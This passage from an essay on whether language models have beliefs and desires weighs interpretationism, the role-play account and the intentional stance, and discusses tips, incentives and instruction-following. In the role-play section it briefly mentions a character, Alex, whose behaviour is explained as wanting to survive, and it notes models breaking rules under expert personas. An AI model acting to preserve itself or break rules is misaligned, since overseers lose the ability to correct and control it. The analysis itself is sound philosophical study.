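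1,200 × (−0.804 log₂ 0.804 − 0.196 log₂ 0.196) ≈ 860 bits,

plus a little more for the five numbers in the formula. The models' priorities are therefore a real pattern in Dennett's sense, though a noisy one. A desire for money would have to shorten the description of what models do with and without a tip, and the irregular results suggest that it usually doesn't.

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did, and someone could say the same of everything a language model writes. They accept this for most of a model's output, including new sentences. But they expect a model can also draw a new picture with typed characters, invent names for its parts and then use the names correctly. Nobody has used those names for those parts before, so the reference can't come from the model's training text.

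They consider whether it comes from the intentions of the raters in post-training, the developers, the user or the reader. They reject the first three because a model could plausibly do the same thing without post-training, if its developers had built it for another purpose, or if a random program had generated the prompt. They find the reader's intentions the most promising. But a reader would understand a sentence blown into the sand by the wind just as well, even though it means nothing.

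Their conclusion is cautious, since they do not claim to have proved interpretationism. They argue that anyone who gives it some chance of being true should become more confident that models have beliefs and desires. Suppose someone gives it a 30% chance. If it is true, they think it 40% likely that models have such states, and the naming example raises this to 70%. If it is false, they think it 10% likely, and the example changes nothing. Their overall confidence then rises from

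0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19% to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28%.

Lederman and Mahowald add that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires too, so the claim doesn't imply that models are especially intelligent.

Shanahan is more wary. In his 2022 paper, he accepts words such as "knows" and "thinks" as convenient shorthand but warns against taking them literally, a temptation that is especially strong with chatbots.

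In a later paper with McDonell and Reynolds, Shanahan suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. Sofroniew and colleagues summarise the idea as a simulator that maintains a range of possible characters, and it shaped how they interpret their own results. On the role-play account, "it wants to survive" can explain Alex's behaviour well without being true of the model that plays Alex, just as "he wants the crown" can be true of Macbeth but not of the actor who plays him.

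The role-play account has a practical advantage when a prompt can change a model's character from a miser to a monk, because predictions based on the character's desires would still work after the change. But actors also have desires of their own, such as to give a good performance, and the account doesn't settle whether a model has anything similar.

Smith and colleagues find the intentional stance useful in practice. They note, citing a 2024 post by Angelou, that people take it towards language models all the time. For example, a programmer may say that Gemini is confused because it thinks the project uses one tool for managing software packages when it uses another. This explanation immediately suggests naming the right tool in the prompt.

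But a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it knows about the user's situation. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. It was then very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim under ordinary questioning, so they concluded that the prompt had changed its belief about which model it was. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When they gave it elaborate fictional roles from a test of honesty, one request to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

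The same method could show how a model interprets the cancer prompt from Windsurf. After the model writes the code, the user could say that it can stop role-playing and ask whether it has a mother. If it immediately says that it is an AI, the sick mother was probably part of a role. If it still says that she is ill, the prompt may have changed what it believes, and a tip or a threat could work in the same way. The answer would not be conclusive, because a model in a conversation has few ways to act on a belief other than stating it. An observer can compare a person's words or an animal's signals with their actions.

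### Do failed incentives show that there is no agent?

One argument against treating models as agents is that agents work harder for things they want, but models do not work harder when offered tips or even the outcomes they rank highest.

The first premise is too strong. A good surgeon would not operate more carefully if a patient offered her $200 during the consultation, because she already wants the operation to succeed. That doesn't mean she has no desires. Similarly, tips might make little difference to a model that mainly wants to complete its task well. The failure of tips shows only that models don't want tips, or that wanting them doesn't affect their work.

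This reply accounts for the results for money better than the results for preferred outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman's models had room to improve, yet they did no better work when offered prizes they preferred. It would be strange for a surgeon to make no extra effort if she could operate better and knew that doing so would save more lives. If the models have desires, those desires are much less connected with one another than a person's are.

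Lederman and Mahowald's standard allows for this, because an explanation can hold in a wider or narrower range of circumstances. When incentives fail, the range is narrower, since beliefs and desires don't predict how hard a model will work for a reward, but they can still predict which option it will choose or which request it will refuse. Someone could reasonably decide that the remaining range is too narrow to call the model an agent, but they would have to say how wide it should be and apply the same standard to animals.

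### Does following instructions show that there is one?

The opposite argument is that ordinary obedience is evidence for the intentional stance. When a user asks a model to try harder, it usually writes a better essay. The intentional stance predicts this from one desire, to do what the user wants, and one belief, that the user wants a better essay. It also predicts how the model will respond to millions of other requests. On this view, an explanation this simple and general should count as a success.

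The obvious reply is that developers trained the model to follow instructions, so the design stance leads to the same prediction. A pocket calculator also follows its user's instructions, and we can explain this without crediting it with a desire to help. Lederman and Mahowald cite the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought people could ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, but that doing so is most useful for machines whose workings they can't see.

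Unlike a calculator's inputs, the instructions people give a language model leave much unsaid. If a user writes "My grandmother will be reading this", we expect short explanations and no jargon, although the user asked for neither. We couldn't predict this just from knowing that post-training rewards obedience. We have to work out what the user wants and assume that the model will work it out too. A defender of the design stance can answer that the desire in this explanation belongs to the user, and that the model only has a trained tendency to satisfy it. For an interpretationist, however, having a tendency to do what users want, across many new wordings, is very close to having a desire to help.

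The argument is weaker when following the prompt's words and helping the user require different responses. Models broke rules when given an expert persona, which is already evidence against a simple desire to help. Smith and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify, in which a user told Google's Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a question about viruses would help him build a biological weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma gave a wrong letter and then wrote that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt his plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that it "wanted" (their quotation marks) both to refuse and to obey. These two desires would explain an otherwise puzzling reply, but two conflicting trained habits would explain it too.

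Instructions containing a small mistake would be a better test. Suppose a user writes, "Answer in one word so that I can paste it into the country column", and the right answer is New Zealand. A model that acts on what the user is trying to do would write "New Zealand", while one that only matches the wording might write "Zealand" or "NewZealand". If a model reliably served the user's purpose in this way, across many mistakes and purposes unlikely to have appeared in its training, a desire to help would predict its behaviour better than a habit of following the words.
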